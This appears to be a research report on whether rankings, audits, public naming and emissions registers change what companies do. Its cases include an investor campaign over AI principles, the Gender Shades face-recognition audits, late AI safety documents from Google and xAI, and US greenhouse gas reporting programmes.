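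Anthropic has replaced the pledge with two other forms of publicity. It will publish risk reports, which explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards fit together, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It will also publish roadmaps of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". It expects the goals to act as a "forcing function" that pushes the company to get the work done, and considers this effect one of the old policy's successes. This is a company's own testimony that publishing a goal can change what its staff do, even without an outside ranking. However, Anthropic will now choose the goals itself, and says it will also grade its own progress in public.

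## Evaluations of a ranking used by investors

Safety grades cover fewer than ten AI developers, so there are few companies to compare. The Digital Inclusion Benchmark ranks 200 technology companies, and a coalition of investors has used it since 2022 to press them on AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which runs the benchmark and convenes the coalition, commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to evaluate its work. *External Evaluation of the World Benchmarking Alliance* (Ploeg, Goburdhun and colleagues, 2023) found little sign that companies compete for rank, but some sign that they learn from the assessments. Many companies published AI principles during the investors' campaign, but there is much less evidence that they changed how they use AI.

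### How the ranking and the campaign work

The Alliance scores companies on access to digital technology, digital skills, safe use and innovation. It ranked 100 companies in 2020, 150 in 2021 and 200 in 2023. A company's AI principles are a public statement of the values it says will guide its use of AI, such as fairness or human oversight, and they commit it to much less than a safety framework does.

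According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, AI principles counted towards only one of the innovation indicators in the 2023 edition, so a company could climb the ranking without doing anything about AI. Ploeg and colleagues report that Apple rose from 14th place in 2021 to fourth in 2023 and publicised its new position. But Apple was not on the Alliance's September 2023 list of companies with AI principles.

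After the 2021 edition, the Alliance wrote to 130 companies that had made no public commitment to such principles. The coalition's investors then asked 44 companies, most of which had made no such commitment, how they governed AI, who was responsible, and whether they planned to publish principles. Shareholders can propose resolutions if a company refuses to talk, but the campaign has relied mainly on dialogue.

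In February 2024, the investors also asked companies to show how they applied their principles, who oversaw AI, and how they assessed its effects on human rights, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI* (2024). By November 2025, the coalition had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion and had expanded its list of target companies from 44 to 81, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025).

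### Testing for a race to the top

Ploeg and colleagues interviewed 36 people, including the Alliance's staff and people from its funders and the companies it ranks. They collected 50 survey responses, 25 of them from companies. They also compared companies' 2021 and 2023 scores on three of the Alliance's benchmarks, which cover digital technology, food and farming, and oil and gas.

They looked for a race to the top by comparing how much the top quarter of companies by 2021 score had gained by 2023 with how much the middle half had gained. The top quarter mostly gained less. On the digital benchmark, it gained 5.5 points less than the middle half among companies that had engaged with the Alliance in 2021, and 7.1 points less among those that engaged in 2023.

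However, among digital companies that had not engaged with the Alliance in 2021, the top quarter gained 5.2 points more than the middle half. The evaluation does not discuss this figure. It may be missing a minus sign, since the result is negative for both groups when the companies are divided by whether they engaged in 2023. If the figure is correct, it weakens the conclusion that there is no quantitative evidence of a race to the top, though companies that had not engaged with the Alliance seem unlikely to have been competing for its approval.

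Slower gains at the top are only weak evidence against competition. Ploeg and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies have fewer easy improvements left. Two leaders could also compete fiercely while both gained less than the companies below them. A more informative test would have been whether companies responded when a close rival overtook them.

The evaluators found the opposite pattern at the bottom of the ranking. Among digital companies that had not engaged, the lowest quarter gained between three and four points more than the middle half. Investors and campaigners may have pushed these companies to improve, or the companies may have had easy fixes available. The evaluators could not separate the two explanations with the data they had.

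### The evidence for learning

To assess learning, the evaluators checked whether companies improved in the areas where they had done worst. For example, if a company ranked lower on digital skills than it did overall in 2021, they checked whether its skills ranking had improved by 2023, and it usually had. In five of the eight areas across the digital and food benchmarks, the improvement was stronger among companies that engaged with the Alliance.

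The innovation area, which contains the questions about AI, had one of the clearer differences between companies that engaged and companies that did not. A negative coefficient means catching up. It was −0.34 for those that engaged and −0.07 for the others, and only the −0.34 differed reliably from zero. This is the best quantitative evidence in the benchmark's favor, though regression to the mean could produce some of the catching up. Companies also chose whether to engage. Those that did could send evidence that researchers had missed, which can raise a score without any change inside the company.

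The regressions control for company characteristics such as industry and continent. Ploeg and colleagues mention no adjustment for new laws or for how fast companies were already improving, and they did not study companies outside the benchmarks. Since the Alliance ranked every company in the data, the regressions cannot separate the effect of being ranked from the effect of being assessed and given detailed feedback.

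The survey asked more directly about practice, and 22 of the 25 companies that replied said they had used a benchmark to identify areas for improvement. Sixteen said it had some influence on their social policies, ten on purchasing and nine on employment practices. Most called the influence minor.

These answers are some of the few in which companies credit a ranking with changes in practice, but they provide little evidence about AI. The survey covered the Alliance's work on every subject, and 18 of the 25 companies had no involvement with any of its coalitions. The evaluators sent out open invitations, so the response rate is unknown, and they warn that very satisfied or very dissatisfied people may have been more likely to reply.

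In interviews, several companies said their scores had risen mainly because they had put more resources into disclosing unchanged policies. Some had adjusted their wording to match what the Alliance wanted to see. The evaluators could not independently verify any example of a company changing its practices in a way that benefited society or the environment. They concluded that companies learn from the benchmarks, but with a bias towards disclosure over "true transformation".

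They advised the Alliance to play down the race to the top and to consider ending its rankings, or at least show percentage scores more prominently beside them. A company can rank near the top of a weak field with a poor score, and readers may mistake its rank for good performance.

The World Benchmarking Alliance had its own doubts about the race to the top, but it defended rankings as a "conversation starter". It also replied that companies cannot score highly through transparency alone, because some indicators measure practices and results. It wished the evaluators had studied more closely what happens inside companies when their disclosure improves. According to the data site Wikirate, the benchmark's 2026 edition still ranks companies.

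### How many companies published AI principles

The World Benchmarking Alliance has counted AI principles repeatedly, most recently in *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, which presents results from January 2026.

| Date | Companies assessed | With AI principles | Principles mention human rights | Assess AI's effects on human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 150 | 33 | – | – |
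| March 2023 | 200 | 44 | – | – |
| September 2023 | 200 | 52 | 31 | 6 |
| September 2024 | 200 | 71 | 38 | 16 |
| January 2026 | 200 | 77 | 41 | 0 (stricter criteria) |

Part of the early rise came from adding 50 companies to the benchmark. Among the 100 companies in the original edition, which give a fairer comparison, 14 had AI principles in 2020 and 15 in 2021, and the number had roughly doubled by early 2023. The World Benchmarking Alliance links this jump to the coalition, and says that some companies, which it does not name, privately confirmed that investors had prompted or hastened their decision to publish.

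The timing does not clearly support this account. Of the 52 sets of principles that existed in September 2023, the Alliance dates 12 to 2022 and five to 2023, without giving months. The coalition launched in September 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so neither event can explain principles published in, for example, June 2022. The Alliance's earlier letters or an investor statement from April 2022 might explain them.

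### The claim that 19 of 44 targets published

The coalition's main result is that 19 of the 44 companies it first targeted published their first AI principles within about a year and a half. That would be 43%, a high success rate for a campaign of letters and meetings.

However, the World Benchmarking Alliance's earlier figures do not fit this claim. In September 2023 it also reported 19 additional companies with principles. Fourteen of those came from the 150 companies in the 2021 edition, and the other five were new to the benchmark. Investors had chosen all 44 targets from those 150 companies, so at most 14 of the 44 (32%) could have published principles by then. Four of the five new companies (Capgemini, HPE, Juniper and NXP) had principles dated 2021, before the coalition existed.

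Another five targets may have published in the following months, which would make the later claim correct, but outsiders can't check this without the names of the 44.

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *How WBA is contributing to changing companies’ policies and practices* credits investors with getting six companies, including the chipmaker Infineon and the software company Twilio, to publish their first AI principles. But the Alliance's 2025 list of responses shows that Twilio never answered the investors. Twilio may have read their letter and acted without replying, or it may have published its principles for unrelated reasons.

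### Companies that investors approached and companies they did not

The 2025 list allows a rough comparison. It names 77 companies that investors tried to engage between 2022 and 2025, and the World Benchmarking Alliance names the nine companies that first reported AI principles in 2025. Six of the nine are on the investors' list: Analog Devices, HCL, Logitech, MTN, ServiceNow and Tele2. The other three are Digital Realty Trust, e& and Kyocera.

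In September 2023, 47 of the 77 listed companies and 101 of the other 123 companies in the benchmark had no principles. Using those counts as denominators, about 13% of the companies that investors approached published principles in 2025, compared with 3% of the rest. The true denominators are smaller, because 19 more companies had published by September 2024. The Alliance's reports do not name all 19, so the rates could be anywhere from 13% to 21% for the approached companies and from 3% to 4% for the others. The comparison also assumes that the benchmark covered the same 200 companies throughout.

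That difference is large, but it is based on only nine companies, and investors did not choose their targets at random. They approached companies in their own portfolios, including many large and prominent ones that may have been closer to publishing anyway. The remaining companies are also an imperfect comparison group, because many had received the Alliance's letters in 2022, and in 2024 the coalition announced that it would extend its engagement to all 200.

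Two of the six companies, Analog Devices and MTN, had never answered the investors. About a third of all the companies on the list had never answered, so companies that replied were not clearly more likely to publish. An unanswered letter might still have an effect, but we expect conversations to have a larger one.

The comparison also does not measure the effect of ranking, because the Alliance ranked both groups. At most, it suggests that a published assessment has more effect when investors pay attention to it.

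Progress has slowed since the campaign expanded. Nineteen companies reported principles for the first time in 2024, but only nine did in 2025, even though the coalition was by then contacting almost twice as many companies as in its first phase. The companies that were easiest to persuade may already have published their principles. The World Benchmarking Alliance had also warned that retreats from regulation in the United States and Europe could reduce the pressure on large companies.

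Stricter criteria also affect the 2026 count. According to Wikirate, a company must now write its own principles, and statements in annual or sustainability reports no longer qualify. The 71 companies from 2024 plus nine new ones would make 80, but the Alliance counted 77, so at least three dropped out. The Alliance plans to publish its benchmarks every two years, so the next count may not come until January 2028.

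### What the principles contain

The number of companies whose AI principles mention human rights rose from 31 in 2023 to 38 in 2024, but their share of companies with AI principles fell from 60% to 53% because that total grew by 19. The share was still 53% in January 2026.

This is roughly what would happen if companies under pressure publish the minimum that will satisfy an investor or earn a point. But companies that publish late may also care less about human rights to begin with, or see fewer ways their products could affect those rights. In the coalition's meetings, several chipmakers argued that they needed no AI principles because they used AI only in limited ways internally.

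Other figures come closer to measuring practice. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024) counted 29 companies that explained how they applied their principles, up from eight a year earlier. The number with an ethical AI committee or similar body rose from 19 to 41. A committee that can block a product could change what a company releases. But these are counts of disclosures, and the Alliance says more research is needed to separate effective committees from those that "exist only on paper".

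The Alliance's counts of companies that conduct human rights impact assessments, which investigate whom a product could harm and how, depend heavily on its criteria. The Alliance counted six companies that assessed their AI systems in 2023 and 16 in 2024, but in 2026 it found none with evidence of a comprehensive assessment. This does not necessarily mean that the 16 companies stopped, because the Alliance had tightened its criteria, and companies that said they conducted assessments rarely disclosed the scope, the groups affected or the results.

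Only Microsoft came close to meeting the new standard. Some of its shareholders had objected that government agencies were using its products to commit human rights abuses, particularly against people of colour. In response, Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to investigate, and published the findings.

Microsoft commissioned an investigation in response to investors' concerns, which makes this the clearest case here of investors changing what a company did. But the shareholders had raised a specific problem with one company's contracts, and the World Benchmarking Alliance does not attribute the investigation to its ranking. The case supports the theory that outside pressure works when it includes a precise demand.

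### Companies that answer only investors or only researchers

By the end of November 2025, 52 of 76 companies (68%) had responded to the investors in some way, and 31 had agreed to a virtual meeting. Amazon and Alphabet are listed as having responded, although both gave only a cursory acknowledgement. Of the world's five largest technology companies, only Microsoft actively engaged, sharing detailed information and giving investors access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer.

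The largest companies were more willing to deal with the Alliance's researchers than with investors. The researchers let companies comment on draft findings and submit more public evidence. Apple, Meta and Nvidia all gave the researchers feedback at some point, but the Alliance's company-by-company list shows them as not responding to investors. The Alliance reports that 19 companies engaged only with its researchers and 17 only with the investors, but the totals from its list are 16 and 18.

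Engagement varied by industry. Of the 20 telecoms companies, 18 engaged with the researchers and 15 with the investors. Of the 20 electronics companies, 11 engaged with the researchers and 16 with the investors.

The Alliance suggests that some companies are comfortable with confidential conversations and others with public assessment. The difference may instead come from which department handles the request. Shareholders usually reach a company's investor relations department, while researchers may deal with its human rights or privacy staff, so a company could seem to prefer one form of scrutiny only because one department is more responsive. The researchers' questions also covered much more than AI, so a company that replied to them may have had little to say about it.

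If the preference is real, a campaign that relies only on public rankings will miss some companies. But a company can talk to investors without disclosing anything to the public. ASML and TSMC, two of the most important companies in the supply of AI chips, engaged only with the investors, and neither had published AI principles by January 2026. Engaging with the researchers didn't guarantee publication either. Spotify engaged with them but ignored the investors, and it had no published principles in 2026.

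Private conversations can reveal practices that a set of principles would not. The German software company SAP requires an ethics assessment for every AI project, has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years, and declines projects that fail its standards. Nokia screens its AI projects and sends in a human rights expert when the screening identifies a risk. The Alliance presents both as good practice without claiming that investors brought them about. If investors privately persuaded a company to introduce a similar check, the benchmark would not reflect the check until the company published it.

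The coalition is now making its private campaign more public. Its December 2025 report was the first to show how each company had responded, and it recommends that investors consider naming companies that ignore them, alongside shareholder resolutions and formal talks with boards.

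## What followed when single AI companies were named for a specific failing

The clearest evidence that publicity can change an AI product comes from software that guesses people's gender from photographs. Researchers showed that three companies' products often misclassified darker-skinned women, and all three companies released more accurate versions within months. In the cases from 2025 and 2026, journalists and campaigners mostly criticised companies for failing to publish a document. Companies often responded by publishing one, but there is much less evidence that they changed what they did.

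### The Gender Shades audit

In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that light-skinned people made up 80% of one well-known collection of test photographs and 86% of another, so a product could do well on either while failing many darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced collection from official photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments and ran it through each company's public service.

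All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, who were about a fifth of the people in the photographs but accounted for more than 60% of the errors. *Gender Shades* recorded error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

The researchers sent the three companies a draft in December 2017 that did not name them. The New York Times covered the results on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named the companies. IBM released a new version 66 days after the draft went out, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company.

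| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

Writing a better document can raise a company's disclosure score but not lower its software's error rate. At least one of the companies did substantial engineering work. In MIT Media Lab's announcement of the study, Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said that IBM's new model used a different neural network and half a million images with a more balanced mix of people. The companies also couldn't train their software on the test photographs, because the researchers had not shared them with any company.

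Outside testing also showed that IBM had overstated its software's accuracy. In its own version of the audit, IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, roughly a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. That is a defensible way to run a test, but a customer who used every answer would have seen far more mistakes.

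### How much of the improvement came from being named

Amazon and Kairos are a rough comparison group because nobody had tested them in 2017, so we can't measure how much they had improved by 2018, when their error rates were high. They probably improved less than the three named companies, which cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by an average of 22.5 percentage points. If Amazon and Kairos had improved by the same amount, their error rates would have started at about 49% on average, close to the rate from random guessing.

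However, the two companies were not chosen at random. The researchers added Amazon after news that it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos's chief executive wrote about the problem in the press while its product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini co-wrote both studies, so she was judging the impact of her own work, although other researchers could repeat the measurements.

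Some of the improvement might have happened without the audit. Puri said IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months, and that it was not specifically a response to the paper. That timeline would mean IBM started in mid-2017, before it received the draft. But Puri also said IBM had set out to address Buolamwini's questions directly, including her benchmark. The audit may therefore have influenced what IBM checked before release, even if IBM would have replaced the old model anyway.

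The link is easier to see at Microsoft. When it announced its update, Microsoft said the improvement addressed recent concerns that such products were worst at recognising darker-skinned women. It said errors for darker-skinned people had fallen by a factor of up to 20. The re-audit found that errors for darker-skinned women had fallen by a factor of about 14, so most of the claimed improvement was real. Gebru's job at Microsoft Research may have helped the findings reach the right people inside the company, which an outside campaigner could not count on.

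Gender Shades also resembles a scorecard, because it compared three companies on the same test. Raji and Buolamwini think this created competitive pressure, since a company that did nothing would look worse once its rivals improved. The results don't show whether the companies responded to that pressure, to embarrassment, or simply to learning that their product had a fault. If they only needed to learn about the fault, the private draft would have been enough without public naming.

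### What later audits found

Amazon is a second test, because it released an updated product after Raji and Buolamwini named it in January 2019. That October, for *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. No earlier audit had covered Clarifai. They compared accuracy for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

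On gender, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.5 points for Amazon, 0.25 points for Microsoft and 19.1 points for Clarifai. We can't compare these figures directly with the earlier ones because celebrity photographs may be easier, although Clarifai's result shows that they weren't easy for every product. Amazon, which had done worst in 2018, seems to have fixed the problem after it too was in the news.

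The gap on guessing age, which nobody had audited, was about 29 points for both Amazon and Microsoft. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that are measured, which would fit the theory that people put their effort into whatever outsiders score. But without earlier figures for age, we can't tell whether Amazon and Microsoft had neglected it, made slow progress, or found it a harder problem. Clarifai's age gap was smaller, at 11 points, partly because it was right only 55% of the time overall.

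NIST, the US government's standards institute, found a similar problem in another task in 2019. It tested 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. False matches are more likely to lead to a wrongful arrest than mistakes about someone's gender are. Raji and colleagues also doubt that gender recognition was the best task to improve, because even an accurate system can harm transgender and non-binary people.

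In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, while Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. These decisions changed what the companies sold, and to whom, far more than the software updates had. Quartz traces IBM's exit partly to Gender Shades, but also describes it as a reaction to that year's protests against racism. The protests were probably the immediate cause, since the audit was by then more than two years old. The audit may have mattered by giving campaigners something specific to cite, as civil rights groups and politicians had done in letters to companies and regulators.

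### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. In July 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on major new models more powerful than any then available. Soon after the release, Transformer argued that Google had broken its promises to the US government. Its article noted that many people considered Gemini 2.5 Pro the best model in the world, and that Google's announcement did not mention safety.

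In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in Fortune on 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that Google had said on 2 April that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a model card was coming. Google published the card a week after the article appeared. On 17 April, Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

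Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". A longer report appeared in late June, according to Fortune (2025). That August, British lawmakers still accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay.

If Google's account of its testing is right, it published information it already had. Writing the card took some work, but there is no sign that the criticism led to an extra test or held back any part of the release. The criticism may not have produced the card either, because Google had published such documents for earlier models and may have already planned this one. The most likely effect is that the card came sooner, but that is uncertain too, because Google first promised it after critics had complained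 and nobody outside the company knows the original schedule.

The embarrassment did not end questions about Google's later models. In 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer reasoning, and pointed to safety evaluations of an earlier model. When pressed, it said it had run additional evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, this suggests that Deep Think had been running on the new model all week, before Google announced it. Google published the Gemini 3.1 Pro card on time, unlike the card for 2.5 Pro. But if Model Republic is right, some users had the model before Google published its card.

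### xAI's missed deadline

xAI had two deadlines for its safety framework. The first came from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that it signed in connection with the AI Seoul Summit (2024), which required companies to publish a framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, but Model Republic describes it as largely placeholders. The company then set its own deadline of 10 May for a final version.

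On 19 February the Midas Project announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Journal of Cyber Policy reported that most of the 16 original signatories had not met every part of their commitment, according to the tracker. The group singled out xAI, Meta and Mistral, among others. It later pointed out that xAI had also missed its second deadline, which Wiggers covered in TechCrunch on 13 May. The next day, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) repeated the story on the technology site Dataconomy.

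xAI did not hurry. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) noted that xAI had never joined the White House commitments but had agreed at Seoul to disclose what its models could do and how people might misuse them. The fuller framework came out in August, three months after xAI's own deadline and six months after the summit's.

xAI had to replace the placeholders, not just release a finished document, and Model Republic says the new version contained a clear risk threshold. Choosing a threshold could change practice if the company tests its models against it and acts on the results. We cannot tell from publication alone whether xAI did either, and the FLI panel later found the thresholds too weak to bind the company.

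Other pressures could explain the timing at least as well. European Union rules for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, the month in which xAI finally published its framework. The company updated the framework again on 30 December, two days before California's law on frontier AI took effect. In that version, xAI (2025) states that the framework complies with the law. The December update therefore looks like a response to the Californian law. The August version could have resulted from the campaign, the European rules, xAI's original plans or a mixture of these.

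The Midas Project named Mistral in the same announcement as xAI and Meta. By December 2025, xAI and Meta had frameworks on METR's list, but Mistral did not. A broken promise and a public tracker were not enough to make Mistral publish one, though Mistral is only one company and may have received less press attention than Elon Musk's xAI.

### The campaign for whistleblowing policies

OpenAI used to require departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, putting nearly $2 million at risk. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

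Here publicity changed a practice. Staff could now leave and criticise the company without losing their equity, which is a stronger result than a new document, and no scorecard was involved. But the press could report the terms only because people who had seen them spoke up. Complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which The Information also mentions, may have added legal pressure. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy followed that October.

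The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) tried to get the same result from other companies without waiting for a scandal. It launched its campaign on 30 July 2025 with support from several organisations (Whistleblowing International Network, *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*, 2025). In a press release, AIWI (2025) named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that had not published their policies. In its launch statement, *AI Companies*, AIWI asked for complete documents that set out who is protected, which kinds of wrongdoing count, and how the company investigates reports. As a second step, it asked for evidence that the policies work.

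The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It argues on its campaign page that these policies contain no trade secrets and that companies in other industries already publish theirs. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025, but most of the other companies did not follow.

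Anthropic mostly disclosed a policy it already had, and the campaign is only one of several possible causes of the disclosure. California's law, whose whistleblower provisions took effect in January 2026, gave every large developer in the state a reason to review its policy that winter. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments limited who qualifies, which made the law's protections narrower than many supporters had wanted.

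OpenAI, the first company to publish its policy, has since faced new accusations about how it treats staff who raise concerns. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company attributed the dismissal to discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. That October, after further dismissals, AIWI's founder argued in Fortune that OpenAI had shown why companies should not police themselves (Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). He campaigns on the issue and is hardly neutral, but the dispute is about whether a particular employee was safe to speak, which a published policy can't settle.

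### A specific demand, a deadline and an easy check

In each case, critics asked for something specific. Google owed a model card, xAI owed a final framework, and the makers of face-analysis software had to fix products that misclassified darker-skinned women. A manager can assign such a task to one person and know when it is finished, so it is harder to answer with a statement alone than a general call to take safety more seriously.

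Google's promise came due when it released the model, and xAI missed a deadline it had set itself. Missing such a deadline gives journalists a story, because the company has broken its own promise and can't easily dispute the standard. Buolamwini and Gebru set something like a deadline by sending the companies their results about seven weeks before the press coverage. AIWI asked companies to publish immediately but could not point to a missed deadline, which may help explain why so few responded.

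Anyone could check whether Google or xAI had published a safety document, so a small group such as the Midas Project could embarrass a very large company without inside information or a regulator's powers. But a poor document also passes this check. Google's first model card ended the complaint that it had none, and xAI's draft let the company say it had published something by the February summit. The failing that Gender Shades measured was as easy to check once the photographs existed, but a company could pass only by improving its product. Outsiders can test current AI models the same way when the failing shows up in the answers a model gives the public, but this won't tell them who inside the company is allowed to delay a release.

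## Public registers without rankings in other industries

Greenhouse gas registers are a good test of whether publishing data without rankings changes practice, because carbon dioxide is easier to audit than AI governance. Anyone who knows how much coal a power station burned can estimate its emissions and compare them with what the owner chose to publish. The registers have had mixed results. A voluntary register in the United States let electricity companies advertise good projects while their total emissions grew, but factories and other industrial sites seem to have cut their emissions by about 8% after a compulsory programme began publishing their data.

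### The Department of Energy's voluntary register

The Energy Policy Act of 1992 required the US Department of Energy to set up a public register where companies could record their greenhouse gas emissions and efforts to reduce them. The department's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) explain that the original 1994 rules were "intentionally flexible" to attract as many participants as possible.

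The rules gave companies a lot of choice (Kim and Lyon, 2014, *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*). A company could report on single projects or on its whole business, and could measure a reduction against a past year or against its own estimate of what would have happened without the project. It could also report lower emissions per unit of electricity instead of lower total emissions.

Suppose an electricity company burns only coal and emits 100 units of carbon dioxide a year. It converts a plant that accounts for 10 of those units to natural gas, which releases about 44% less for the same heat, saving 4.4 units. But it also burns more coal elsewhere to meet growing demand, adding 8 units. Its emissions have risen to 103.6, yet it could truthfully register a reduction of 4.4.

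Companies had reasons besides publicity to take part. Consultants advised them that voluntary action might delay regulation. In 2002 President George W. Bush promised tradable credits to companies that could show real emissions reductions, but the Department of Energy decided in 2005 that it had no authority to award them (Lewis 2025, *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*).

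The register was a success by the usual measures of participation. *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2007) reports that the number of organisations filing each year rose from about 100 to more than 200. The direct reductions they claimed rose from 63 million metric tons in 1994 to 277 million in 2004.

Kim and Lyon could test such claims because American electricity companies must also report their fuel use to a federal regulator. A company officer certifies those figures, an independent accountant checks them, and errors can bring significant penalties. The companies had no practical way to capture carbon at the time, so Kim and Lyon could calculate each company's emissions from the carbon content of its fuel.

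In *Strategic environmental disclosure* (2011), Kim and Lyon found that electricity companies that took part in the register reported reductions while their emissions rose. These companies tended to be large and under strong pressure from regulators. Taking part had no significant effect on how a company's carbon intensity (its emissions relative to its output) changed over time.

Kim and Lyon followed up in 2014 with a study of 54 participating companies, covering 1995 to 2003, and found that many had claimed less than they achieved. They think these companies played down environmental spending when they worried that shareholders would see it as a waste of money. An AI developer could similarly say little about an expensive safety programme while trying to raise money from investors who want faster releases.

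It is unclear how much companies exaggerated their reductions. The follow-up reports a median gap between claimed and actual reductions of 5.5% of the claim. But the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), which announced an early version of the research, reports that emissions had increased in 323 of 550 reports. A company that claims a cut while its emissions rise is wrong by more than 100% of its claim, so the two results are hard to reconcile unless the analyses used different baselines or samples.

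It is also unclear how campaigners affected participation. The early version found that participants were more likely to be in states with many members of environmental groups, while the 2011 paper found that pressure from such groups made companies less likely to join. The follow-up, which covered only companies that had joined, found that growing companies exaggerated more. But in a state with an average number of members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, growth had about a third of the effect on exaggeration that it would have had in a state with no members. Outside scrutiny may therefore have made the reports more honest.

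### A more favourable result from manufacturers

*The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* (Morgenstern et al., 2008) used confidential census data to match manufacturers in the same register with similar factories that had not joined. Participants' electricity costs fell by 4% to 8% relative to the comparison group, and the difference lasted at least three years. Their fuel costs did not change measurably.

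This is some evidence that a register without ranks or penalties can change practice, since a factory can't lower its electricity bill by changing what it reports. The government agency that ran the register also believed that staff at many large corporations had learned to estimate emissions through it and could learn from each other's projects. Companies that filed under the HAIP framework have described similar benefits.

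Still, the result is fragile. The study covered two kinds of cost in two voluntary programmes, and only one of the four comparisons showed a lasting saving. In the other programme, Climate Wise, participants' electricity costs rose by 3% to 5% before the difference disappeared. Matching also can't remove selection based on traits that census data don't record. For example, a factory with an unusually keen energy manager might both join a register and replace its old motors.

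The department tightened the rules in 2006 and required participants to report on the whole company. It suspended the register in 2011 for lack of money, and in May 2025 it proposed to rescind the reporting rules.

### The compulsory reporting programme

In 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring large industrial facilities to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and report them every year. The programme covered more than 6,200 facilities, which produced about half of all US emissions. The EPA published the first data in January 2012, so facilities measured their emissions for two years before outsiders could see the results.

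*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) used that delay to separate the effect of publication from that of measurement. It compared American facilities with Canadian ones, which faced similar markets and had been disclosing emissions since 2004. American emissions fell by 7.9% relative to Canadian emissions by 2013, whereas the two should have continued to move together after January 2012 if publication had made no difference. The reported p-value of 0.014 implies a plausible range of roughly 2% to 14%.

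The reductions don't seem to have come from moving production abroad, because they were concentrated in industries such as cement, where production is hard to move. The facilities' owners also increased capital spending, as we would expect if they were buying more efficient equipment.

Tomar thinks managers used the data to compare their facilities with their competitors'. A cement manufacturer may know roughly how much a local rival produces. Once the rival's emissions are public, the manufacturer can estimate which plant burns more fuel per ton of cement, and ask an engineer to find out why. Four results support this explanation:

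- Emissions became more alike within each industry, with the spread falling by 20% to 31%.
- Facilities that looked worse than their peers in the published data made larger cuts afterwards. More recent data that the EPA had not yet published did not predict these cuts.
- Companies that often looked up competitors' financial filings cut emissions by more than other companies did.
- The cuts were largest where facilities had initially used different industrial processes and so had more to learn from one another.

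The second result is evidence against the possibility that high emitters were simply due to improve anyway. If they had been, the newer, unpublished figures should have predicted their cuts at least as well as the old published ones.

Tomar found no significant fall in emissions when facilities started measuring them and reporting them privately to the EPA. This counts against the idea that companies improve mainly by preparing a disclosure, although the test relied on estimates of pre-2010 emissions. A company might also learn more from answering a governance questionnaire than from measuring emissions, because several departments have to agree on who is responsible for what.

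Unranked data may have worked partly because companies expected Congress to act on it. The effect was larger for facilities whose senators favoured action on climate change, and Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public.

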